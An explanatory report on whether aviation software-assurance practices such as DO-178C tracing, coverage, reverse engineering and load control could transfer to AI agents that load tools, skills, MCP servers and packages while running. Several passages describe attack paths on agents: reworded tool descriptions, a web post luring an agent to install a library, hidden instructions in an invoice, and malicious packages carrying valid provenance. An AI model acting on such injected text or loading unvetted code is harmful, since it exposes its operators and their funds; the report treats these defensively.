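# Which high-assurance provenance practices could transfer to AI agents that load tools and models at run time

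## What an agent loads, when it loads it, and what provenance can establish

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects the next step and carries it out through other software, for instance by querying a database or sending an email. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 5,399 such programs and sorted their parts into agents, prompts, models, callable capabilities, stored memory and policies that restrict certain actions. Third parties supply many of these parts. A component is any third-party part that shapes what an agent does, such as a code package, a server that offers tools, a file of instructions or the model itself.

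Industries where bad software can cause serious harm have established ways to decide whether outside code may go into their products. Aircraft makers certify their software under the DO-178C standard. Some governments require suppliers to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product and how they depend on each other. Many companies let their developers fetch packages only from approved sources.

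Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it, how they built it and whether it has changed since. For a Python package, that record might list the registry, the maintainers and the source code they built it from. Assurance is evidence, produced by a planned process, that justifies confidence in a system, such as test results that cover every requirement for an autopilot.

High-assurance provenance practices developed around software whose components mostly stay the same after release. Agents load tools, instructions and sometimes models while they run, so how well the practices transfer depends a good deal on what an agent loads and when.

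A hypothetical manufacturer runs an agent that pays supplier invoices. A hosted model, which the company reaches through a provider's application programming interface (API), reads each invoice and chooses the agent's steps. A smaller model, a document classifier that the company downloaded, separates invoices from other incoming files. A local server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects the agent to the company's ledger, and a vendor's remote MCP server checks suppliers' bank details. One skill, a folder of written instructions from an accounting consultancy, covers how to match invoices to purchase orders. When a supplier sends a file that nothing on the machine can open, the agent finds a Python package that can, installs it and continues.

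### From build to mid-task

Binding time is the moment a component's exact content becomes fixed. For the invoice agent's components, binding time ranges from weeks before the first payment to the middle of a payment.

The classifier can bind earliest, when someone at the manufacturer downloads its weights (the numbers that training produced) and packs them with the agent at build. Even then, the version can drift. According to *Download files from the Hub*, the guide to the download tool for Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, a request fetches the latest version from the publisher's main branch unless the caller names a particular revision, such as a commit hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The label "main" moves whenever the publisher adds something, while a commit hash always points to the same files. The loading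 software turns "main" into one exact commit as it loads, according to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, so the company can find out afterwards which version it got, though the same line of code may fetch a different one next month.

Some downloaded models also include code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied five model-sharing platforms where some models run custom code on the user's machine during loading if the user has turned on an option such as "trust_remote_code". A team that records only the hash of the weights file has no record of that code.

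The local MCP server and the skill arrive at installation. Many such parts now come in plugins, packages that install skills, tool servers and settings together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user first adds a marketplace, which Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* describes as a catalogue of plugins with a source for each. The user then opens a plugin's details, chooses who gets it and confirms. Claude Code normally copies the plugin to a local cache and, according to Anthropic's installation guide, also installs any other plugins it depends on. The plugin's MCP servers start automatically once the plugin is enabled. For a plugin from a custom marketplace, the details pane may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the contents at installation, so a user can approve a plugin before learning what it contains.

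Plugins can change again at session start. If automatic updating is on, Claude Code updates the copies on disk after a session begins, but the current session keeps the versions it has already loaded and the next session loads the new ones. Automatic updating is on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and for those that users add from their claude.ai accounts, and off by default for the rest. If a plugin's author sets a version number, users receive an update only when that number changes. But the author chooses the number, and it doesn't guarantee what the plugin's files contain.

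A hosted model is hard to classify. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID will stay the same for the life of that ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four releases or updates of the model behind "chat-latest" between May 5 and August 6, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Even a fixed version is available only until the provider retires it. OpenAI, for example, moves models from active to deprecated to shutdown. The manufacturer never holds the weights of a hosted model, so it cannot hash them and has to trust what the provider says about them.

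Skills are stored on disk from installation, but the model reads their instructions only when a task calls for them. The format's site, Agent Skills, describes three stages. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instruction file into its context, the text from which the model works. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts from the folder as needed. In the example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the model opens a skill for PDF documents, then a second file about filling in forms, and can run a script that extracts the form fields without reading the script. Anthropic advises users to audit skills from less-trusted sources before use and to watch for instructions that send the agent to outside network addresses. An audit at installation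 covers only the folder's contents at that time, not what those addresses serve later.

With tools from an MCP server, binding moves into the task itself. The protocol is in very wide use: Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains it, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits in July. For the vendor's bank-details server, the sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, runs like this:

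1. Client software inside the agent asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns the list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs.
3. The client puts the descriptions into the model's context.
4. The model, partway through an invoice, selects the tool that checks bank details and fills in the account number.
5. The client sends the call, the vendor's code runs on the vendor's machine, and the result goes back into the model's context.

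The list may change over time. Each reply carries a lifetime during which the client can treat it as fresh (five minutes in the specification's example), and a server should notify subscribed clients when its tools change. In a code sample in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a running server changes a tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it", which triggers such a notice. Clients do not always act on the notice, according to *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, where a participant counted two clients with the same gap. Because the model acts on the description, new wording can change what the agent does even if nobody has changed a file on the manufacturer's side.

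The code behind the tool is even harder to track. A tool's definition has fields for its name, description, icons, inputs, outputs and behaviour labels, but none for a hash of the program, so the vendor can replace the program between two calls without changing the tool's listing. The July 2026 revision also removed sessions, so any request can reach any copy of the server, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two calls within one payment may therefore reach different versions while the vendor is upgrading the server.

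The last case is the Python package. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that searches the web for hotels in Berlin, reads a blog post about a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a library that the post recommends. Nobody knew of the library when the agent went into service. Common package managers also let a package run code during installation, so a malicious package can do damage before the agent uses it.

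For the invoice agent, the order comes out roughly as follows.

| Component | When its content becomes fixed | Who can change it without asking the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Document classifier | Build, if the team names a commit hash | Nobody, until the team downloads it again |
| Local MCP server | Installation | Anyone who can push an update to that machine |
| Skill | Installation, though the model reads it mid-task | Anyone who can write to the folder |
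| Hosted model | Weights: when the provider issues the ID. Surrounding software: no fixed point | The provider |
| Remote MCP server | Each call | The vendor |
| Python package | Mid-task, at the moment of installation | Its maintainers, up to that moment |

In ordinary software, most of this is settled before deployment. Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that imports numpy, a widely used numerical library. The name resolves to one specific file, with a known hash, before the program goes live. This holds for teams that practise pinning, which means naming one exact version and refusing any other, but not every team does. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) reports that the security organisation OWASP makes a similar distinction in its list of risks for agents, between supply chains that exist before deployment and components that agents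 discover and load as they run.

Yang and colleagues go further and call the agent's supply chain non-enumerable. That seems too strong for the invoice agent, whose owners chose five of its six components and could list them today. They could not list the package, know what the vendor's server will be running next week, or predict which tools the model will call. Wang and colleagues met the same limit on prediction in their own analysis. They could map the tools an agent can reach but not the order in which it will use them, because the model's output steers execution. Yang and colleagues also count the documents an agent reads as dependencies, since text can steer a model. An invoice containing a hidden instruction is a real danger, but it is an input to the job, not a component that anyone could approve in advance.

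### Four questions about a component

A practice for vetting components may answer any of four questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

What is the component? A name and version number give a rough answer, and a hash gives an exact one.

To check whether anyone has altered a component, the manufacturer can compare its current hash with the one recorded on approval. This works for the classifier, the skill and the local server, which are stored on the manufacturer's own disks. For the remote server, the manufacturer could hash the tool descriptions, which would detect changes to their wording but not to the server's code.

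Signatures and attestations help establish who made a component and how. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the consultancy signs its skill, the manufacturer can confirm that the skill came from the consultancy. An attestation is a signed statement about a component, for instance that a certain build service produced a package from specific source code.

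Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether a tool or model is fit for a particular use. An invoice classifier may be exactly the file its publisher released and still misfile Polish invoices because its makers trained it on English ones. Malicious code can also have an accurate record of origin. Badlani and Bansal describe how attackers in May 2026 pushed malicious packages through a legitimate project's own build pipeline, so the packages carried valid provenance. Establishing fitness requires assurance for the specific job, because a skill that is good enough for drafting reminders to suppliers may not be good enough for paying them.

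All four are separate from the question of what the agent may do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that identity controls, permission controls and action logs can all work perfectly while the agent runs on a compromised dependency that someone swapped in the day before. The paper adds that an answer about what the agent is composed of can become outdated between one request and the next. This is routine with the later binding times in the table.

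There are broadly four positions on how to handle components that an agent loads at run time. The first is to approve a fixed configuration, as aircraft certification does, by examining one exact set of components, recording it as the baseline and controlling every later change. The second is to keep an inventory, an SBOM that also covers models, prompts, skills and tool servers, so that the owner knows what the agent contains when a component turns out to be bad. The third is to restrict the agent to sources and versions that the organisation has already approved. The fourth is that, because components change so late, the system has to verify each one as it loads and limit what that component can do once it is running.

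## How DO-178C admits third-party code into aircraft

Aircraft certification is the most developed example of approving a fixed configuration. A company that wants to put software on an airliner (the applicant) has to show a regulator what the software must do, how engineers built it and how they checked it. The approval then covers that version of the software in that product. DO-178C, a standard from 2011, sets out what the applicant has to show. RTCA, the American standards body that publishes it, charges for the text, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and researchers at NASA have described most of its contents.

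The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of complying with airworthiness rules, but not the only one. The standard is not law, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

Under DO-178C, off-the-shelf software must meet the same objectives as code the applicant writes. If the supplier's evidence falls short, the applicant must provide the rest. A manufacturer can therefore use almost anyone's code, as long as someone can produce the evidence for it.

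### Levels and objectives

Engineers first carry out a separate safety assessment to find the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, they follow ARP4754B, a guideline for whole aircraft systems. The result sets the software level, from A to E. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes Level A failures as those that could kill several people and destroy the aircraft, and Level E failures as those with no effect on safety.

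For each level, DO-178C lists objectives, which are statements the applicant must show to be true, such as "High-level requirements comply with system requirements". Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
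| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The largest step between software levels is from D to C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, writes out the argument that the standard leaves implicit. At Level D, the applicant mainly has to show that the software's requirements correctly reflect the aircraft system's needs and that the finished program meets them. At Level C, the applicant also needs low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and has to check the source code against them.

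Level B adds seven objectives. Three concern whether engineers can verify the design and code, three concern whether the design and code suit the computer that will run them, and one raises the standard of testing. Level A adds only two more, both about the thoroughness of testing, but it requires a second person for many more of the checks.

Holloway and Graydon point out that nearly all of DO-178C's objectives are about correctness, and that correct software is safe only if its requirements already cover every hazard. Critics of the standard often miss this assumption. DO-178C leaves the job of ensuring that coverage to the separate safety assessment. If the assessment overlooks a hazard, a team can meet all 71 objectives and still build software that does not address it.

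They also found that neither the standard nor its supporting documents usually explain why a particular set of objectives is enough. Members of the committee that wrote the standard agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. The case for the standard therefore rests heavily on its record. An FAA-sponsored study found that compliance costs were generally high and that the resulting systems had excellent operational histories. This record supports the standard as a whole but is much weaker evidence for any single part that another industry might want to borrow.

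### Tracing and coverage

The standard's basic method is to link each system requirement to the software requirements that carry it out, then to the code, the tests and the test results. Engineers can follow these links down from the requirements to check whether they have built and tested everything they promised, or up from the code to check whether each piece serves a requirement.

A link between two requirements is reliable only if the engineer who records it has checked that they match. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a report for the FAA, gives the example of a system requirement to block reverse thrust when there is no weight on the wheels. The linked software requirement sets a signal called REVERSE THRUST to "true" when a certain bit in memory is zero. To confirm that the two match, a reviewer has to find out whether "true"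 means blocked, whether zero means that the wheels are on the ground, and how quickly the bit changes when the wheels touch down or leave the ground. An engineer who knows only that the code seems to work could easily record the link without checking any of this.

Structural coverage checks in the other direction, from the code back to the requirements. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose in this aircraft. The measurement is especially useful for third-party code because it exposes functions that no requirement calls for.

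The required test coverage depends on the level. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to take every decision both ways. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take a hypothetical fuel valve that opens if (A and B) or C, where A means that the pump is running, B means that the pilot has selected the tank and C means that the emergency override is on. Suppose the programmer types "or" in place of "and". One test with A and B true and C false opens the valve, which is enough to run the statement that opens it. A second test, with all three false, keeps the valve shut and completes decision coverage. The faulty code gives the right answer both times. For MC/DC, the team needs four tests:

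| Test | A: pump running | B: tank selected | C: override on | Valve should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but give different results, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. The faulty code fails test 2 because it opens the valve with the pump off. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. With ten separate conditions it would take 1,024, while MC/DC can need as few as 11.

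At Level A, engineers must also verify any code the compiler added that they cannot trace to a line of source code. These requirements depend on someone being able to state the purpose of each part of a program, which is one reason aviation bodies are writing separate rules for machine learning.

### Reusing code that someone else wrote

The easiest case is software that a regulator has already approved on another aircraft. Under the FAA circular, the applicant first reviews the software's history for safety-related trouble in service, airworthiness directives (orders from a regulator to correct an unsafe condition) and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation. The applicant must plan how to resolve any problems found. The applicant then checks the software's level. Software approved at Level B under the previous edition, DO-178B, can go into a Level C system,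 but using it in a Level A system requires extra evidence from the applicant.

If the history and level are acceptable and nobody needs to change the code, the original approval can serve as the basis for the software in the new installation, but the installation itself still needs approval. Holloway and Graydon think the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of specific products is sensible, since whether the evidence is adequate depends on details that only a real project has.

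Ordinary commercial software is harder to approve, because the evidence often doesn't exist or the supplier won't share it. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (Krodel, 2001) surveyed the problem for the FAA when DO-178B was in force. Without records of how a product was developed, Krodel wrote, a regulator must either reject it or judge it on some other basis. Companies were then combining several workarounds. They wrote the missing documents afterward, surrounded a component with a "wrapper" that limits its inputs and outputs, separated it from more critical software, or cited its service record. Krodel judged typical commercial components better suited to Levels C and D, because the strict testing and independence required at Levels A and B made the components hard to use there.

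Krodel also explained why regulators should not accept a weaker case for code just because it was bought off the shelf. If an alternative method led to the same approval more cheaply, developers would soon abandon the normal process for their own new code too. The alternative therefore has to provide equivalent confidence.

Third-party code is hard to justify by its service history. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists separate DO-178C headings for whether the history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how problems were collected and analysed. Years of use on office computers reveal little about how code will behave on a flight computer, where inputs and timing differ. Hours on an old version may not count towards a new one, and a clean record means little if users had no reliable way to report faults. Download counts, which people often treat as a sign that an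 agent's package or tool server is sound, would fall well short of this standard because they don't show which version ran, under what conditions or how often it failed.

### Writing the missing documents

When an applicant has the code but not the evidence, the usual remedy is reverse engineering. Rierson's *Reverse Engineering* quotes DO-178C's definition of this as the "process of developing higher level software data from existing software data." Engineers read the source code and work out the requirements and design it should have had.

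One objection to deriving requirements from existing code is that the code will naturally satisfy them, so meeting them proves nothing. Romanski and colleagues warn that when low-level requirements merely restate the code, tests based on them exercise what the programmer wrote and can no longer reveal what the programmer got wrong or left out.

The paper's example of leftover debugging code is more serious. A programmer adds lines to record the program's internal state and forgets to remove them. Normally a reviewer would find no requirement for those lines and ask why they were there. In careless reverse engineering, someone writes a requirement for them and someone else writes a test for it, so the lines no longer look like a mistake.

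As a safeguard, Romanski and colleagues recommend that the applicant use experts who know what the software is supposed to do and name them in the plan for the regulator. The experts check the reconstructed requirements against the needs of the aircraft, and reviewers reject requirements that follow the code too closely.

Regulators have generally accepted reverse engineering, but with reservations. Romanski and colleagues received 162 responses to their survey on airborne software, and 40 per cent of respondents had worked on a project that used reverse engineering. Of those responsible for approvals, 18 per cent said they reject any such project. But developers reported initial rejections in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and most of the projects that were accepted had to change their plans first.

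#### An Ada library on the Boeing 787

The best-documented case is the runtime library of GNAT, an open-source compiler for the language Ada. The library comes with the compiler, and Ada programs depend on it to support features of the language while they run. Anyone can read its source code, but the code did not come with the requirements, design records and requirements-based tests that certification calls for.

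Verocel, a company that specialises in certification evidence, produced them for Smiths Aerospace (now GE Aviation), with help from AdaCore, the company that maintains GNAT. The work covered a reduced version of the library, intended for safety-critical programs, and went roughly like this:

1. Engineers took the high-level requirements from the Ada 95 reference manual and from AdaCore's description of the parts of the language that certified programs may use.
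2. They reconstructed the low-level requirements and the architecture from the source code.
3. They wrote tests from the finished requirements, in the normal direction, then ran them and measured structural coverage.
4. AdaCore staff, who knew what the original authors had intended, reviewed the reconstructed material, and the team recorded their objections as problem reports.

The final package contained a requirements specification, a design document, tracing records, a vulnerability analysis, test procedures and results, problem reports, and records of configuration and quality control. It passed four audits. The FAA accepted the library for the 787, to support programs up to Level A.

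Some requirements could not be recovered from the code. The code of a library's sine function, for example, shows how it calculates the answer but not how accurate that answer has to be. Verocel acknowledged in its paper on these mathematical functions that reverse engineering could not supply a precision requirement. The library was also general-purpose, so it had no aircraft-level requirements to trace to.

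This approval was under DO-178B, but it remains a fair guide to DO-178C, whose committee aimed to improve the standard "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). Two of the three people who wrote the case study worked for Verocel, so their praise for the method deserves some caution. But the FAA's acceptance doesn't depend on their opinion, and it shows that open-source code written by outsiders can reach the highest level if someone does the work.

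#### What the work turned up

Romanski and colleagues also reviewed Verocel's records of 13 reverse-engineering projects, covering about 250,000 lines of code. The code was complete and working, and its developers had already debugged it, but Verocel's engineers still recorded 2,064 problems in the two most serious of four grades, or about eight per thousand lines. Errors in the top grade had to be fixed. The next grade included faults that might be harmless in context, such as a square-root function that returned a wrong value for negative numbers in a program that never passed it one.

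Engineers found 54 per cent of the problems while analysing the material to write the missing documents. Tests, coverage measurement and other automated methods together found 23 per cent. The data comes from one company, which graded its own findings, and nobody ran a comparison on the same code. The result still deserves weight, because working code from a known supplier contained many faults, and people found most of them by having to explain what the code was for.

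The method suits stable code. If a component keeps changing, Romanski and colleagues advise stopping work until it is stable, because engineers have to redo requirements and tests after each change and the costs become very high. Many of the packages and skills that agents use are updated far more often than an aircraft library.

### Unused functions, shared evidence and tools

Third-party code usually does more than the buyer needs. DO-178C distinguishes between extraneous code, which nobody can trace to any requirement, and deactivated code, which has a known purpose but is not meant to run in the buyer's configuration. An unused function in a bought library is a typical example of deactivated code.

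The applicant normally has to remove extraneous code and assess whether removing it requires new tests. Deactivated code may stay if the applicant shows that it cannot run by accident, or that it runs only in the configurations meant to use it. This can be a lot of work for a large general-purpose component, so the applicant has a reason to cut the component down first. The Ada library on the 787 was a reduced version.

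Once the evidence exists, others can use it. AdaCore now offers the certified library as part of a commercial product, and Verocel negotiated the right to sell the certification package. The FAA has a scheme for reusable software components. The supplier submits the component and its evidence as part of a first aircraft project and identifies which objectives the evidence meets fully, which it meets partly and which are left to the next user. If the FAA accepts the submission, later applicants can take credit for the completed work. They still have to meet the remaining objectives and show that the component suits their aircraft.

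Third-party software can also affect an aircraft when engineers use it to build or check the aircraft's software. DO-178C calls such a program a "tool"; examples are code generators and coverage analysers. The tools that an AI agent calls are different because they run as part of the system. A DO-178C tool needs qualification when it replaces or automates work that the standard requires and nobody checks its output. Compilers often do not need qualification, because engineers test the compiled code.

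The evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on the harm the tool could do. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to a tool that could insert an error into Level A software. A tool that could only fail to detect an error falls into one of the two lowest levels. For the Ada library, Verocel used its own test harness, coverage analyser and tracing software, and qualified them as verification tools where necessary. If a tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA circular calls for a new analysis of the effect.

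### Loading software into an approved aircraft

After an aircraft is certified, maintenance staff can load new field-loadable software without removing the equipment from the aircraft. DO-178C's provisions for this are its closest parallel to an agent loading a component, and they strictly limit when loading may happen.

The circular sets out three protections. The equipment must guard against corrupted or partial loads, to a degree that matches the software level. Someone must be able to verify the software's part number once it is in the equipment. A mechanism must prevent anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function during flight or any other safety-critical phase. DO-178C adds that the loading system should detect wrong combinations of software, hardware and aircraft, which can occur even when the file is intact.

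A more basic duty, which the standard calls load control, applies from Level D upwards. Holloway and Graydon explain that load control ensures that only authorised versions go into aircraft and that the operator knows which versions are in which systems. An agent that finds and installs a package halfway through a payment does nearly everything these rules exclude, since nobody has authorised the version and the agent loads it while working.

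User-modifiable software allows more freedom. For example, an airline might change the forms its pilots use in a messaging system. During certification, the applicant defines what users may change and shows that no change within those limits can interfere with the rest of the software. The approval then covers all such changes, so users can make them without going back to the regulator.

DO-178C also covers parameter data items, which are files, such as tables of settings, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. The applicant has to manage each file as a separate item and show that it is correct and complete, even at Level D. Parameter data items are the closest thing in the standard to an agent's prompt file or skill. But an engineer can check a settings table because it has a defined structure and a known range of values, which free text interpreted by a language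 model lacks.

### Keeping track of what was approved

All of these rules depend on knowing exactly what the approved software is, which the software configuration index records. The index identifies the executable program, each source file, any previously developed software and the instructions for building the program, along with integrity checks if the applicant uses them. It resembles an SBOM but also ties the list to one approved build and to the evidence for that build.

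A companion index lists the compilers, test equipment and other tools. It matters because two versions of a compiler may turn the same source into slightly different programs, as Holloway and Graydon point out. With both indexes and the archived files, engineers can rebuild the approved program years later.

Faults go into problem reports, which stay open until someone resolves them. A company that wants to reuse the software on another aircraft has to go through the open reports and consider what each would mean there, because a fault that was harmless on the first aircraft may not be harmless on the second.

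Any modification calls for a change impact analysis. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA circular, describes its contents. Engineers start from a named baseline and list the changes, the problem reports those changes will close and any new functions. They then consider the software level, development process, tools, processor, configuration data, interfaces and code, including unedited code that the change could affect, and identify the work they need to repeat for each. A small correction may require only a few tests rather than a repeat of the whole certification. But a person has to carry out the analysis before the new version goes into service.

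For the invoice agent in the earlier example, this would mean treating a new version of the accounting skill as a proposal. Someone would compare it with the approved version, decide which behaviours it could affect and test those before the agent read it. This does not work for the vendor's remote server, because the manufacturer has no baseline to compare it with.

### Separating programs of different levels

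A modern aircraft computer may run several programs, which seldom all have the same software level. Without a barrier between them, a fault in a minor program could overwrite a critical program's memory or take up all the processor's time, so the applicant would have to develop every program to the highest level among them.

Partitioning confines each program to its own memory and its own share of processor time, so that a failure in one does not spread to another. The software that enforces this separation must meet the highest level required of any program it separates, and the applicant must show that the partitioning holds, even at Level D. DO-178C allows less thoroughly examined code in this way because strong evidence for the partitioning lets the applicant do less work on the component itself.

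Partitioning does not stop one program from sending wrong data to another. If an autopilot relies on a wind estimate from another program, a bad estimate will still reach it through the approved channel. The safety assessment is supposed to catch this and assign the wind program a software level that reflects what depends on it. The problem is worse for AI agents, because the text a tool returns can influence everything the model does next.

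### Honest error

DO-178C deals with mistakes and does not address deliberate deception. The wording of the FAA's loading rules reflects this, since they guard against "corruption" of a file and "inadvertent" use of the loading function. A common way to detect a corrupted file is a cyclic redundancy check, a short value that changes when bits are damaged in transit, but an attacker who deliberately alters the file can calculate a new value to match.

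A separate family of aviation security standards, chiefly DO-326A and DO-356A, covers deliberate tampering and has the applicant analyse who might attack the aircraft's systems and how. An applicant may need both DO-178C evidence and security evidence for the same software.

The two concerns partly overlap. Tracing and coverage are good at exposing code that has no stated purpose, which includes a hidden malicious function unless someone inside the project writes a plausible requirement for it. Independent review makes this harder, but the reviewers are looking for mistakes by a colleague they trust. The load checks offer less protection. A check of part number and file integrity would have accepted the malicious packages of May 2026 because their provenance was valid.

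## The case for approving a fixed agent configuration

Aviation regulators are working out how to approve machine learning, and their early answers keep the central rule of DO-178C that each approval covers one exact version and any later version needs its own. Applying this rule to an AI agent would mean assessing how much harm the agent could do, freezing everything that shapes its behaviour, gathering evidence on that exact configuration and requiring a new approval for every change.

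The main reason to approve a fixed configuration is that test results apply only to the configuration tested. Suppose the manufacturer tests its invoice agent on 2,000 old invoices and it handles them all correctly. A week later, the ledger server updates itself and its tool descriptions change, so the results may no longer hold. If nothing can change without approval, the agent that pays suppliers is the same one that passed the tests.

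Approving a fixed configuration has support in aviation. The Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for US aerospace companies, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that current certification will largely suit models that stay fixed after training, while systems that adapt in operation will need new regulatory approaches. The FAA and EASA also start from fixed models. But all three are writing about aircraft, where a model usually has one narrow job. The case for freezing a general-purpose agent draws on their reasoning without having their endorsement.

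### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service and stays the same while it operates, so engineers can assess it during design, like any other part. They may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before anyone uses it.

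A learning system keeps changing while it operates, so nobody can qualify each version in advance. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats this as a research topic. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

The invoice agent's document classifier is clearly a learned system. The agent as a whole is harder to classify. Its models may have frozen weights, but it can save notes to memory, receive a reworded tool description or install a package, and any of these may change how it handles the next invoice. The FAA's test is whether the designer controls the changes, so the agent is more like a learning system until its owner prevents such changes.

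Freezing an agent also doesn't make its output repeatable. The FAA and the Aerospace Industries Association both describe learned models as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. According to a glossary from The Air Current, an aviation news service, a frozen model can be deterministic if it runs on suitable hardware. Language models, however, usually generate text partly at random. A frozen invoice agent might match an invoice correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Freezing it lets the manufacturer measure that error rate and rely on the figure for longer, but only by running each test many times.

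### What aviation keeps and what it replaces

Two of DO-178C's basic methods, tracing requirements and measuring structural coverage, fail inside a neural network. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, because training sets the weights and no single weight has a purpose anyone can state. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100 per cent structural coverage and reveal almost nothing.

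EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which its March 2024 concept paper defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and cope with disturbances. Much of the evidence concerns the data. Developers have to show that it is correct and represents the conditions the model will operate in, and test the model on data they kept out of training. They also document each step from raw data to finished model, so that an auditor can find out how they produced a particular version.

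Broadly, aviation bodies keep the practices that surround a model and replace the ones that depend on reading its insides.

| DO-178C practice | Approach to machine learning |
|---|---|
| Safety assessment and software levels | Kept, but early approvals cover only the lower levels |
| Requirements and tests for the whole system | Kept |
| Normal rules for the software that runs the model | Kept |
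| Control of versions and changes | Kept, and extended to datasets and training runs |
| Tracing requirements to code | Replaced inside the model by records of data and training |
| Structural coverage | Replaced by measured performance on separate data and tests of robustness |

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, the computer and software that run the model must stay consistent with what engineers validated during certification. If either changes, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and someone has to analyse which objectives to assess again.

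EASA will initially accept no machine learning in Level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labels, it will initially accept only Level D. It also forbids developers to give part of a machine-learning component a lower level than the rest of the system would require. EASA attributes these limits to a shortage of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives. Learning assurance does not yet have a record comparable to the decades of safe flying that support DO-178C.

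#### The joint standard

EASA's guidance is not binding, and regulators in Europe and North America would like a common standard. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee said it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It was then working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee missed that target, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, now due on December 31, 2026.

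The first edition will cover models up to Level C that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen. Once such a model is in service, the committee treats it as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not. The edition leaves out information security and human factors.

A frozen language model would not qualify under these rules because its makers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The committee has left that method for a second edition, and an analysis of what the standard would need to add for it is not due until June 2027. So aviation's experts want both a frozen model and enough understanding of its training method to say what evidence that method calls for.

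According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different complaint, which is that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they deliver. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and for the range of inputs its data covers. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

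The FAA's approach suits agents better. A company that rents a language model can measure how well the finished agent handles invoices, but it could not produce most of the evidence for learning assurance because it cannot show how the provider chose the training data.

#### First cases

Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, has taken a small neural network through the FAA's process. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a job previously done by a computationally demanding algorithm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is Level D. Collins described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being a small part of a larger system. Cofer works for Collins, so the paper's description of the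 project as a valuable pathfinder is partly the company's view of its own work. However, the FAA did approve the document that records the agreement.

Research for the FAA has moved on to harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured safety argument for a Level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The work is a research exercise, not an approval of the system.

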